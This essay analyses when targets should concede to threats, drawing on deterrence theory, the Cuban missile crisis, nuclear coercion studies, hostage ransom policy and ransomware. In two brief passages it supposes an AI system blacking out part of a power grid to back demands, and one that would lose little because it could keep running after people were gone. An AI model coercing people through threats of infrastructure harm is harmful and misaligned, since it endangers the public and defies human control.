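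Suppose a threatener who could kill everyone would do so 10% of the time after a refusal and 2% of the time after a concession. If the target knows the capability is real, p − r is 0.08, as in the table. Even with the harm capped at eight billion deaths, conceding now would prevent 640 million expected deaths. No sensible threshold would exclude a probability of 8%. Hanson's penalty doesn't help either, because the evidence has already overcome it. Even if the target began with odds of one in eight billion, it would need only 33 bits of evidence to reach even odds, about as much as a record of 33 coin tosses contains. A weapons test that many countries detected independently might provide that much.

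Suppose nobody can check the claim, and the target thinks there is one chance in a billion that it is true. The difference between p and r falls to 8 in 100 billion. With eight billion lives at stake, that is still an expected 0.64 of a life, which is worth far more than five dollars. The cap alone therefore doesn't justify refusing. But if the target pays someone who is probably bluffing, people with real weapons may learn that threats work. If this raises the chance of a later catastrophe by even one in a billion, paying does more than 12 times as much harm as good. Because bluffing is so easy, the target has good reason to refuse when it can't check the claim, though the case for refusing is weaker if it can keep the payment secret.

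A threatener can demonstrate a capability without showing that it would use it. An AI system that shut down part of a power grid would prove that it could cause blackouts, but not that it would black out the whole country if people refused its demand, or leave the grid alone if they agreed. It would still have access to the grid after a concession, so the probability of a national blackout after conceding (r) might be almost as high as the probability after refusing (p). To estimate either probability, people would need to know what the threatener stood to lose by carrying out the threat.

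## How deterrence theory and nuclear crises treat catastrophic threats

Nuclear strategists have asked since the 1950s what a threatener would lose by carrying out its threat. The strategist Daniel Ellsberg thought blackmail and deterrence were the same activity, since both use threats to influence someone else's choices. In a March 1959 lecture, which RAND reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), he described this activity as a game in which the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept that choice or punish the victim.

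### Critical risk

The critical risk is the highest probability of punishment at which the victim does better to resist than to comply. In the simplest case, the threatener always keeps its word and nobody will make later threats, so r and D are both zero. The victim loses c for certain by complying, or H with probability p by resisting. Resisting is better as long as pH is less than c, so the critical risk is c/H.

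If the loss from conceding (c) is 10 and the harm from punishment (H) is 1,000, the victim should resist unless punishment is more than 1% likely. If H is 1,000,000, that threshold falls to 0.001%. A threat of terrible enough harm would therefore seem to work even if the victim barely believed it.

If the threatener might break its word, the critical risk is r + c/H.

| H | Critical risk if r = 0 | Critical risk if r = 10% |
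|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.001% |

A more powerful weapon makes the concession trivial compared with the threatened harm, but it doesn't make the threatener's promise to spare a victim who complies any more reliable. A victim who sees a 10% chance of punishment even after complying should resist unless resisting makes punishment clearly more likely than that.

Victims may resist even when they trust the threatener's assurance, because they doubt the threat will be carried out. Ellsberg pointed out that threats are inherently hard to believe, since carrying them out usually harms the threatener. Once the victim has refused, punishing him can't change his choice, and a threatener who would also be ruined has a strong reason not to follow through.

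Ellsberg listed four ways around this. A threatener can bind itself irrevocably, like the blackmailer with the program she couldn't stop. It can put up a forfeit, something it will lose if it backs down. It can make the victim unsure what would be rational. Or it can appear irrational or actually be so, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was. A forfeit helps only if losing it would be worse than carrying out the threat, and a government has nothing to stake that is worth as much as its own population. Binding works better in theory, but it risks the kind of commitment race Kokotajlo described.

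### A threat that leaves something to chance

The United States could no longer credibly threaten to start a nuclear war once the Soviet Union developed the means to respond with a similar attack. The India Forum (2025) reports that the expected casualties from an American attack were a closely guarded secret, but Ellsberg remembered 600 million as one of the rough figures.

In a confidential 1959 RAND paper, "The threat that leaves something to chance", Thomas Schelling argued that a government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still make a credible threat by doing something that might lead to one by accident. He compared this to two climbers near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but a climber can "credibly threaten to fall off accidentally by standing near the brink". In brinkmanship, the threatener coerces its opponent by creating a shared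 risk of disaster that it doesn't fully control and that lasts until one side backs down.

The risk of disaster has to be high enough to make the victim give in and low enough for the threatener to accept. The threatener must also lack full control over it, because a victim who expected the threatener to stop just in time would have nothing to fear. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven’t got but one more day*, describe this as a controlled loss of control. They note that if threats never went wrong, a threatener could make them as large as it liked, since it would never have to carry them out. But the victim may refuse, or the disaster may happen by mistake, so a threatener who would also suffer should use the smallest threat that works. If its only weapon is enormous, it can reduce the threat by making the harm less likely.

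### Whether the threatener shares the harm

This suggests that larger weapons needn't make coercion more dangerous on average. At the critical risk, the victim's expected loss from resisting is always c. With the figures above, 1% of 1,000 and 0.001% of 1,000,000 are both 10. A threatener who shares the harm has no reason to create much more than the critical risk, so the risk should fall as the harm grows. The phrase "neutrality of escalation", from the subtitle of the economist Barry Nalebuff's *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* (1986), fits this adjustment.

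The adjustment depends on the threatener having something to lose. Suppose the threatener would gain 10 by winning and lose K if the disaster happens. It will accept a risk of up to 10/K to win, while the victim still resists at any risk below 10/H.

| Victim's loss (H) | Threatener's loss (K) | Victim gives in above | Threatener will risk up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
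| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.001% | 100% |

Neither side gains an advantage when both losses grow together, but when only the victim's loss grows, the threatener can create a thousand times more risk than the victim will tolerate. A threatener who would lose only 10 doesn't need brinkmanship, because it can threaten certain disaster.

The expected loss from a policy of refusing therefore depends on how much risk the threatener will accept. Against a threatener who shares the harm and stops at a 0.001% risk, someone who refuses loses 10 on average, the same as someone who concedes. If the threatener is willing to carry out the threat in full, someone who refuses could lose the full 1,000,000. *Factors of extortion scenarios* accordingly lists a threat that hurts the target much more than the threatener among the conditions that characterise extortion. Some groups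 would be hurt less than their targets because they value martyrdom, and an AI system might be too if it could keep running after the people and cities were gone.

A threatener with nothing to lose may not carry out its threats, since it may also have nothing to gain. But Ellsberg's reason for doubting the threats no longer applies, and a small motive, such as maintaining a reputation, might be enough to make it act. The adjustment between harm and risk also has a practical weakness, because it assumes that somebody can set the probability of a catastrophe at one in 100,000 and keep it there.

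### The Cuban missile crisis

In mid-October 1962 an American spy plane photographed nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. Some of the missiles could reach Washington. President Kennedy's advisers at first discussed only military attacks, but by 20 October most of them preferred to begin with a naval blockade. Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdraw the missiles.

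Dixit and colleagues consider the blockade of Cuba a case of brinkmanship. It was unlikely to start a nuclear war immediately, but Kennedy couldn't control everything that followed. The navy mostly kept to its standard procedures even after the defence secretary told it to act more gently. General Curtis LeMay sent nuclear bombers past their usual turning points towards the Soviet Union without the president's knowledge. On 27 October a local Soviet commander shot down an American plane over Cuba because he interpreted his orders more broadly than Moscow intended.

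The same day, a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo surfaced near American ships, whose crews didn't know about the torpedo. In a recent account that Dixit and colleagues retell, American aircraft dropped flares to take photographs, and the captain thought they were attacking. He ordered a dive and told his crew to prepare the torpedo. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, was still outside because a signalman ahead of him had got stuck in the conning tower. He saw an American destroyer signal an apology and told the captain, who cancelled the order.

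During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Ellsberg, who was in one of the government's working groups, estimated the chance of war at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. He and his superiors thought that American nuclear superiority would force any rational opponent to back down. Kennedy put the chance at 20% when the blockade began, and reportedly said later that it had been between one in three and even. Ellsberg eventually concluded that the higher estimates were right. Although he had known how many missiles each side had, he had not known how far the leaders were losing control.

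### A model of the crisis

Dixit and colleagues model the crisis as a game of Chicken that lasts 13 days. Each day, both sides choose whether to concede or hold out. If one concedes, it loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both concede on the same day, neither gains or loses. If both hold out, the game continues unless nuclear war breaks out, and the probability of war rises each day. Either side can reduce the risk only by conceding.

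Each side also has a private rating of how bad nuclear war would be. The other side knows only that this rating is between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. Leaders who rate war worst give in early, so those who remain are increasingly the ones who mind war less. One leader in ten never gives in, because he minds war less than losing.

In a one-day version, war is certain if both sides hold out, and each side's possible loss from war ranges from 0 to 4. A leader who would lose exactly 2 in a war is indifferent between conceding and holding out. If half of his possible opponents concede, he loses 0.5 on average by conceding. If he holds out, he has an equal chance of winning 1 or losing 2, which also averages a loss of 0.5. Leaders who would lose more than 2 concede and the rest hold out, so each side holds out half the time and war follows in a quarter of cases. The same calculation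 applies when war would be worse.

| Highest possible cost of war | A leader concedes if war would cost him more than | Chance that each side holds out | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.01% |

In this model, both sides fear war, so the worse it would be, the less likely it is, in exact proportion. Suppose instead that one side doesn't mind war and the other knows this. The indifferent side never concedes, and the other gives in unless war would be less bad for it than conceding. War is no more likely than before, but the side that fears it almost always concedes.

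In the full game, Dixit and colleagues set the chance of war at 1% on the first day and at roughly Kennedy's figure of 20% or more in the middle of the crisis. It rises sharply on 26 and 27 October and reaches 100% on the 28th, when they assume the Americans would have invaded as planned. The probability of disaster is then near 50% on Saturday 27 October and near 60% for the crisis as a whole. The abstract of an earlier version, by Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), also gives a figure as high as 60%.

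They call their inputs guesses, and the result shouldn't count as independent evidence that war was likely, because those inputs included Kennedy's estimate and the assumption that nobody could have avoided war after the 28th. The model is more useful for showing how moderate daily risks can build up while each side waits for the other to give in.

The model also assumes, surprisingly, that even the most frightened leader considers nuclear war only ten times as bad as losing the confrontation. Dixit and colleagues varied this maximum from 5 to 20 times and found that the results didn't change much, but that range excludes anyone who thinks war is a thousand times worse than losing. Such a leader should have conceded at a far lower risk of war. Perhaps Kennedy and Khrushchev cared more about prestige than most citizens would have wanted. Dixit and colleagues suggest instead that both men may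 have underestimated the danger until the near-collisions of the last two days.

### The missiles in Turkey

Kennedy's concessions, as well as his firmness, helped end the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that if the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, the United States would promise not to invade Cuba and would remove its own missiles from Turkey after a few months. The offer on Turkey would lapse if the Soviets made it public. Khrushchev announced the next morning that he would dismantle the missiles in Cuba, though the two sides didn't settle the details until 20 November.

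The United States gave up little by agreeing to remove its missiles from Turkey, because they were obsolete and it already wanted to replace them with a submarine in the Mediterranean. Keeping the agreement secret protected Kennedy's reputation for refusing such trades, although the Soviets later tried to make it partly public. Turkey lost the most, because it saw missiles on its soil as a matter of prestige and a firmer sign of American commitment than a submarine that could sail away.

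The concession may not have made any difference. Khrushchev seems to have decided to back down before he received the offer, and three days earlier the Soviet leadership had been willing to settle for a promise not to invade Cuba. But Kennedy didn't know this. If the offer made war even one percentage point less likely, and a war would have killed 100 million people, it saved a million lives on average, which far outweighed the loss of a few old missiles.

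The crisis therefore doesn't support a rule of refusing every demand, since both leaders conceded something and each could present the result at home as less than a surrender. It better supports the third position, because Kennedy refused to accept the missiles in Cuba but made a concession that didn't weaken the United States' ability to resist the next demand.

### Limited wars that might escalate

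*Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War* (Kenkel and Schram, 2024) compares two kinds of nuclear-age conflict. In the Cuban missile crisis, each side waited for the other to lose its nerve. In many other conflicts, the actions that created the risk also changed the situation on the ground.

In Kenkel and Schram's example of a contest of nerves, a defender can respond to a challenge cautiously, keeping 40% of a disputed asset at a 5% risk of war, or boldly, keeping 75% at a 20% risk. Suppose the whole asset is worth 1. For a defender who would lose 1 in a war, the bold response is worth 0.40 and the cautious one 0.33. For a defender who would lose 2, the bold response is worth 0.20 and the cautious one 0.28. So the more resolved defender, who has less to lose from war, takes the greater risk. Kenkel and Schram prove that in every contest of this type, more resolved actors run greater risks and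 do better on average. Several earlier analyses had reached the stronger conclusion that more resolved actors always win, which Robert Powell questioned in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*.

The pattern can reverse when responding is burdensome. In another of Kenkel and Schram's examples, the less resolved defender finds a cautious response almost as burdensome as a bold one, so it chooses the bold one and accepts a 20% risk of war. The more resolved defender can respond cautiously with little burden and accepts only a 5% risk. A target therefore can't safely conclude from a threatener's reckless behaviour that the threatener is willing to fight a catastrophic war, because it may only lack a less burdensome way to get what it wants.

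In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram (2025) examines how the risk of accidental nuclear war affects a country trying to deter a conventional attack. The defender first decides how strong an army to have. The challenger then decides whether to attack, and if it does, the defender can give in or fight. A war can end in victory for either side or in a nuclear exchange, and a longer war creates more chances for an accident.

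To deter an attack, the defender must be willing to fight, and fighting must be bad enough for the challenger. A risk of nuclear war makes fighting worse for both sides, which strengthens deterrence if the challenger needs more discouragement but weakens it if the defender's willingness to fight is in doubt. Schram's formulas give the following results for invented figures in which both sides value the asset equally and would suffer the same losses from fighting.

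| Value of the asset to each side | Chance of winning that the defender needs, without nuclear risk | With nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| High (1.4) | 70% | 56% |
| Low (0.6) | 70% | 76% |

Nuclear risk lets a defender deter an attack with a smaller army when the asset it is protecting is valuable. For a less valuable asset, the defender needs a larger army, because otherwise the danger of nuclear war would discourage it from fighting. Schram concludes that the prospect of catastrophe can't by itself make a defender's threats credible. If the nuclear risk is high and the defender expects to do badly in a conventional war, it may prefer to give up the asset.

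Nuclear risk can also encourage aggression. Evenly matched armies tend to fight for longer, so a government that fears an accident may use overwhelming force to finish quickly. Schram thinks this could help explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so decisively. Powell's earlier model, in which more conventional force always adds to the nuclear risk, predicts restraint and fits cases such as the Kargil War between India and Pakistan. Schram limits his model to disputes that don't threaten either country's existence, and says it doesn't cover the Cuban missile crisis, where the risk arose without any fighting between the two sides.

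### The record of nuclear coercion

In 2013, the journal *International Organization* published two statistical studies of whether nuclear weapons help governments get their way, and the studies reached different conclusions. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, examined more than 200 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001. A compellent threat demands that the target do something or give something up, whereas a deterrent threat tells it not to act. The study found that threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states.

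Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* studied 52 crisis dyads, or pairs of nuclear-armed opponents in a crisis, and found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to achieve its aims. Kroenig argues that a state with nuclear superiority is willing to run greater risks than its opponent because it expects to suffer less in a war.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies asked different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether having nuclear weapons helps a state win an explicit demand, often against a country that has none. Kroenig asked whether having more of them helps against another nuclear power, and he counted success in defending the status quo as well as in changing it. Nuclear weapons could therefore help a state resist demands without helping it much to make them. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a threat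 works best when the state making it could seize the disputed object by force and would suffer little from carrying out the threat. A nuclear attack usually meets neither condition, since it would destroy territory worth having and provoke other countries.

Kroenig's 52 dyads come from only about 20 crises. A single crisis can supply several dyads, as when the United States, Britain and France faced the Soviet Union. The observations therefore aren't independent, and a few unusual crises could have a large effect on the result. The number of weapons may also be a proxy for something else, such as general military strength or wealth.

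Selection effects complicate both studies, because researchers can count only the threats and crises that happened. Suppose a nuclear state has 100 disputes with weaker countries. In 60 of them, the weaker country gives way before anyone makes a threat. In the other 40, the weaker country resists and the nuclear state makes a threat, which succeeds in eight cases. The success rate of its threats is 20%, although it got its way in 68 of the 100 disputes. A state without nuclear weapons might get its way without a threat in only 10 of 100 disputes, then make threats in the other 90 and succeed in 27. Its threats would have a higher success rate, 30%, even though it got its way in only 37 disputes.

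Selection can also work the other way, if governments make threats only when they expect the target to give in. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for these effects, but no correction can fully account for disputes that ended before anyone recorded them. The low success rate of nuclear threats is therefore good evidence that targets don't always yield to a powerful enough weapon, but weak evidence about what would happen if governments announced that they would never yield.

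Cold War strategists also expected more nuclear blackmail than there was. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, those fears never came true because the superpowers were much more cautious than Hitler had been. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, so there are more possible blackmailers, and some may be less cautious.

### Russian nuclear threats since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine revived these arguments. As the invasion began in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen, and within days he raised the alert level of Russia's nuclear forces. In September, shortly before annexing four Ukrainian regions, he promised to defend Russian territory by every available means and said he wasn't bluffing. NATO governments refused to send troops to fight or to enforce a no-fly zone, and they withheld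 some longer-range weapons for many months. But they kept arming Ukraine despite repeated Russian warnings, and by the end of 2024 they had supplied tanks, fighter aircraft and missiles.

People who wanted the West to do more argued that holding back would reward nuclear threats. If Russia could keep conquered territory because other countries feared its weapons, any nuclear state could try the same, and countries without nuclear weapons would have good reason to acquire them. Ukraine had given up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for promises to respect its borders, and Russia broke its promise. They also pointed out that a nuclear attack would harm Russia too, since it would risk retaliation and might lose the support of China and India, and that Russia hadn't used nuclear weapons after earlier arms deliveries it had warned against.

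Those who urged caution replied that Western countries had less at stake in Ukraine than Russia did and should therefore have a lower critical risk. Russia as a whole would suffer terribly from a nuclear war, but Putin was making the decision, and he might lose power or his life if he lost the conventional war. For him, escalating might not be much worse than backing down. Those urging caution also worried about accidents. Kenkel and Schram mention that a Russian general might strike the supply lines running through NATO countries, by mistake or on purpose.

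Kenkel and Schram think the West armed Ukraine to help it fight and to put pressure on Russia, and that Western leaders considered this worth the risk. They don't think the West was playing Chicken. This description seems right, but it doesn't show whether those leaders estimated the risk correctly. If each new kind of weapon carried a 1% chance of nuclear war, the West could send ten kinds and still have about a 90% chance of avoiding nuclear war. That Russia didn't respond with nuclear weapons is some evidence that it was bluffing, but less than supporters of bolder action often suggested.

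The disagreement narrows if we look at what each concession would have meant. Governments that withheld a missile could send it later, and several did. Recognising Russia's annexations or ending all support for Ukraine would have been much harder to reverse, and would have left Russia better placed to make its next demand. The West could therefore reasonably be cautious about particular weapons without giving in to Russia's larger aims. This caution still did harm, because Ukrainians were dying while their allies waited to see how Russia would respond.

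### Eighty years without a nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This may show that deterrence works, but it would be fairly likely even if the danger were high. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% each year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would be 45%. At 0.1% each year, it would be 92%. Someone who began by thinking these two annual risks equally likely should now be about 67% confident in the lower one. Over the next century, an annual risk of 1% would mean a 63% chance of nuclear war, compared with about 10% for the lower risk.

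The record of years without nuclear war may overstate how well deterrence works, because if an earlier crisis had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it as a failure. Most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors, so the record is still useful evidence, but it is least informative about the worst outcomes.

Researchers have tried to make up for the missing data. A study from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory considers historical cases, expert judgement, probabilistic risk assessment and the theory of complex systems. Whichever of these methods researchers use, they can't check their estimates against a series of past nuclear wars. In a risk assessment, for example, analysts can estimate how often warning systems give false alarms, but they have to guess how a frightened leader would respond to one.

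The record is even less informative about individual decisions. If the chance of war over Cuba was 60%, the crisis had a 40% chance of ending peacefully. If the chance of war was 1%, as Ellsberg first thought, a peaceful end was 99% likely. The peaceful outcome therefore raises the odds of the lower estimate against the higher one by a factor of only about two and a half, which isn't nearly enough to show that Kennedy was right to take the risk.

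## Whether refusal has reduced kidnapping and ransomware

Nuclear crises are too rare to show whether refusing a threat prevents later ones, but kidnappings and ransomware attacks happen often enough for researchers to count. American officials have claimed that the kidnapping figures support their policy of refusing concessions. In a 2012 speech quoted by Jenkins, David Cohen, then the Treasury official in charge of fighting terrorist finance, said that hostage-takers knew which governments paid and seemed to prefer not to take Americans or Britons.

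### Kidnappings after a concession

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) tested Cohen's claim in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, which advertise that they don't pay; the European Union without Britain; and ten "concessionaires", whose governments reportedly pay ransoms. Eight of the ten concessionaires are also in the European Union, so the results for the last two groups don't independently confirm each other.

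The table shows how often kidnappers won a concession, using figures from the study that Jenkins reproduces.

| Hostages from | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| The ten concessionaires | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Someone still made a concession in about one in ten American hostage cases after 2001, though not necessarily the American government. The study therefore compares countries whose hostage cases fairly rarely lead to concessions with countries whose cases lead to them about twice as often, and it can't show what would happen if nobody ever conceded.

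Brandt and colleagues used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model, which treats the number of kidnappings each month as varying randomly around an average rate that jumps at certain dates, called changepoints. The researchers estimated how probable each date was from the data rather than choosing the dates themselves. They could then examine how the rate responded when kidnappers had recently won concessions.

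"Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers" (2016) found that terrorists' successes in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries. For 1978–2013, the increase was 26% to 57%. For the United States and Britain, the estimate is of the increase they avoided by refusing concessions, so kidnappings of their citizens didn't necessarily fall by that much.

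Concessions may not have caused the whole increase. By the study's estimates, kidnappings of European Union citizens rose after 2006, and kidnappings of citizens of countries that made concessions rose after 2008. Al-Qaeda's North African branch was expanding at about that time, in former French colonies where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. A growing group can collect more ransoms and kidnap more people even if the ransoms don't cause the additional kidnappings. But ransoms probably also helped the branch grow, so the effect of concessions is hard to separate from the effect of the branch's growth.

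### Why other studies find little deterrence

Jenkins found little historical evidence that refusal reduces kidnapping. One database lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, including 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and at least 118 in the 1990s. There was no clear drop after the United States adopted its policy of refusal in 1973. Americans were the most frequent victims, followed by Britons, although the United States and Britain are the two countries best known for refusing.

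*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by the Washington think tank New America, similarly finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. It covers 1,185 Western hostages taken between 2001 and 2016. The United States again had the most with 225, followed by Italy with 148, France with 143 and Britain with 137. New America attributes most kidnappings to general instability in places such as Iraq and Yemen.

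Totals like these are weak evidence against deterrence, because they don't account for how many people from each country the kidnappers could have reached. If there were ten times as many Americans as French people in dangerous places, each American was about a sixth as likely to be kidnapped as each French person.

Comparing kidnapping rates by nationality also can't show whether refusal works if kidnappers learn a captive's nationality only after the capture. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton concluded in a 2015 study for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center that this is often the case. Suppose each captive would bring a $1 million ransom, and one in five is American while the rest are European. If the United States refuses to pay, the average ransom falls from $1 million to $800,000. Some kidnappers may then give up, but this would protect Europeans as much as Americans, so a comparison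 between the two would show no effect.

The studies also count different things. New America includes hostages held by pirates, but Jenkins doesn't. Some researchers count people and others count incidents, which can matter a great deal when kidnappings are rare. Turkey came first in Loertscher and Milton's list of victims, mostly because jihadists took 77 people in two incidents.

Secret payments affect every study. In 2014 al-Qaeda's Syrian affiliate released the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis after negotiations by Qatar, which had reportedly arranged ransoms for Europeans. Everyone involved denied paying for him. If researchers record a secret payment as a refusal, and the kidnappers respond by taking more hostages, those kidnappings will wrongly count as evidence that refusing doesn't work.

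Any effect of refusal is harder to detect because some kidnappers want something other than a government concession. In Uruguay, the Tupamaros, an urban guerrilla group, often kidnapped people for publicity and made no demands, so the government's refusal to bargain gave them little reason to stop. Other kidnappers want money and will accept it from any source. Argentina's government took a hard line, and guerrillas there began kidnapping company executives instead. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Refusal may have protected officials while putting people whose employers would pay at greater risk.

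Conceding has a worse record in some places. Brazil released 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in 1970, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, whom guerrillas kidnapped in December 1970. But by the mid-1970s kidnapping had declined in Brazil, Uruguay and Argentina. Jenkins thinks this was mainly because the governments suppressed the groups responsible, often brutally. HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life and Death Dramas* points out that the decline nevertheless strengthened the belief that refusing concessions worked.

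Kidnapping within the United States also suggests that punishment matters more than refusal. Families there routinely pay, often with the FBI's help, but kidnappers usually go to prison and the crime is uncommon. But Brandt and colleagues found that killing or wounding terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, a result they attribute to the dominance of religious fundamentalists. This suggests that a government can't count on force to reduce kidnapping when refusal doesn't. It doesn't directly contradict Jenkins, since a group can lose many fighters and survive.

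Jenkins thinks there is better evidence that conceding encourages kidnapping than that refusing deters it. This difference matters less than it seems to for the basic comparison, because D depends on how many more threats a government would face if it conceded than if it refused. D can therefore be large even if refusal never reduces kidnapping below its present level. Given the evidence, D is likely above zero for kidnappings, but a precise figure such as 87% is less certain.

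### What refusal does to the hostages

The harm to people already in captivity is easier to see. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 32% of their British ones, compared with 12% of non-American Western hostages. In New America's data, jihadists freed 81% of hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. All four Americans whom the Islamic State held in Syria died, while 14 of its 16 continental European hostages there went free.

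The Syrian comparison is more convincing than the others because the captors and the place were the same. But the Islamic State also had a stronger motive to kill Americans, whose air force was bombing it. France was a prominent enemy of jihadist groups too, yet its hostages did much better, which suggests that ransom payments explain at least part of the gap.

Recorded deaths of French hostages rose after France hardened its policy in 2010. In July of that year, France tried to rescue Michel Germaneau, an aid worker held by al-Qaeda's North African branch, and his captors killed him after the raid failed. President Nicolas Sarkozy called this a major turning point, and France resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. New America recorded 16 French hostage deaths in 2001–2016, 12 of them after the raid. The average rose from 0.4 deaths a year before the raid to about 1.8 after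 it.

The increase doesn't show the effect of withholding money alone. Besides Germaneau, four of the hostages died in rescue attempts or in reprisals for real or threatened raids, and France kept paying some ransoms, including to the Islamic State in 2014. Changes in the number of French hostages, and in who held them, could also have affected the deaths. But rescue is often the main alternative to paying, so its dangers are also dangers of refusing to pay. Rescue attempts against jihadist captors killed the hostage 20% of the time.

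In one of these attempts, in December 2014, American forces in Yemen tried to free Luke Somers, an American journalist. Somers and a South African hostage, Pierre Korkie, both died. Korkie's captors had already received $200,000 for his release and were due to free him within hours.

Combining the two kinds of evidence gives a rough idea of whether refusal reduces hostage deaths overall. Suppose terrorists kidnap 100 people under a policy of refusal and kill 47 of them. The table shows how many would die if conceding led to more kidnappings but made captors less likely to kill.

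| Share killed if the government concedes | Deaths with 64% more kidnappings | Deaths with 87% more kidnappings |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 20 | 22 |
| 25% | 41 | 47 |
| 35% | 57 | 65 |

If American hostages would have fared as well as other Westerners, conceding would have led to fewer than half as many deaths as refusing, even on the highest estimate of how much concessions encourage kidnapping. Refusing saves lives if jihadists would have killed 35% of American hostages even under a policy of conceding. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. The table also leaves out the suffering of hostages who survive and the killings that ransom money funds, both of which count in favour of refusing.

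### The Shalit exchange

A concession can also do its worst damage years later. Palestinian militants captured Gilad Shalit, an Israeli soldier, near the Gaza border in 2006. Hamas held him until October 2011, when Israel agreed to free 1,027 prisoners in exchange for him. One of them, Yahya Sinwar, was serving four life sentences for killings, including those of Palestinians he suspected of working with Israel. He became the leader of Hamas in Gaza in 2017 and helped plan the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Palestinian militants killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

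Most of this harm is part of c, because it came from releasing a man who later organised a massacre. But the exchange may also have increased the incentive to take hostages. On the day of the massacre, Saleh al-Arouri, a senior Hamas official, said the group had enough captives to free all the Palestinian prisoners in Israel.

Critics of the exchange can make a strong argument from rare outcomes, even if nobody could have predicted Sinwar's career. The exchange saved at most one life, Shalit's. If each of the 1,027 prisoners had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a later attack that killed 1,200 people, the expected loss was about 1.2 lives. Governments may easily overlook a risk this small when a captive's family is campaigning outside the prime minister's office.

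One case can't show how large the risk was. People remember Sinwar's release because of what followed, but an estimate would have to include all the prisoners in other exchanges who never killed again. Hamas might also have attacked even if Sinwar had stayed in prison, though perhaps later or less effectively. It had other capable leaders, including Mohammed Deif, who ran its military wing and wasn't a prisoner in Israel.

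The exchange shows why it matters whether a government can reverse a concession. In 2014 Israel re-arrested dozens of the freed prisoners in the West Bank, where its forces could reach them, but it had no similar power over those in Gaza.

### Fewer ransoms, more ransomware

Ransomware provides far more cases, and victims have become much less willing to pay. The cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis estimates that 28% of victims paid in 2025, the lowest rate it has recorded (Help Net Security, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, 2026). Coveware, which helps victims deal with extortionists, puts the current rate below one in four. Its report *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) found that just 15% of the firm's clients paid in the second quarter of 2026 when criminals stole data without locking any systems.

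*State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey report by the security company Sophos, shows less refusal. Among organisations whose data attackers had encrypted, 48% paid the ransom, close to the average for the previous few years. The figure covers only victims of encryption, who may be unable to work until they recover their files. Victims of data theft alone can usually keep working, so they have less to gain by paying.

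Ransomware gangs have claimed more victims even as payment rates have fallen, which suggests that refusal does not deter attacks quickly. Check Point, another security company, counted 2,830 victims on the gangs' websites in the third quarter of 2026, more than in any earlier quarter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) reports that the research firm Comparitech counted 2,627, 61% more than a year before. Only 247 of those organisations had confirmed an attack.

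Ransomware gangs list victims mainly to press them to pay, so victims who pay quickly may never be listed. A fall in payments could therefore raise these counts even if attacks did not increase. But this can't explain the whole rise. If 23% of victims paid at first and none of them were listed, a fall in that share to zero would lengthen the lists by only 30%. Gangs also sometimes claim attacks that never happened, which may explain more of the rise.

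Attacks may also have increased because they are cheap. Help Net Security's *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (2026) reports that basic access to a company's network sells for under $500, down from about $1,427 in early 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 the median ransom was $400,000. If only one victim in a hundred paid that much, a gang would still receive an average of $4,000 per attack, eight times what it paid for access. Gangs have other expenses and many attempts fail, but ransomware could still be profitable after a large fall in the payment rate, so deterrence may require nearly every victim to refuse.

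Victims seem to be refusing mostly for their own benefit. Coveware says they increasingly doubt that paying will protect them. When police took over the LockBit gang's systems in February 2024, they found data that the gang had promised to delete. MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid a gang called The Gentlemen in 2026 to delete stolen data, and the gang later tried to extort MIP's clients. In cases like these r is close to p, so a victim has little reason to pay even if it doesn't care about later attacks.

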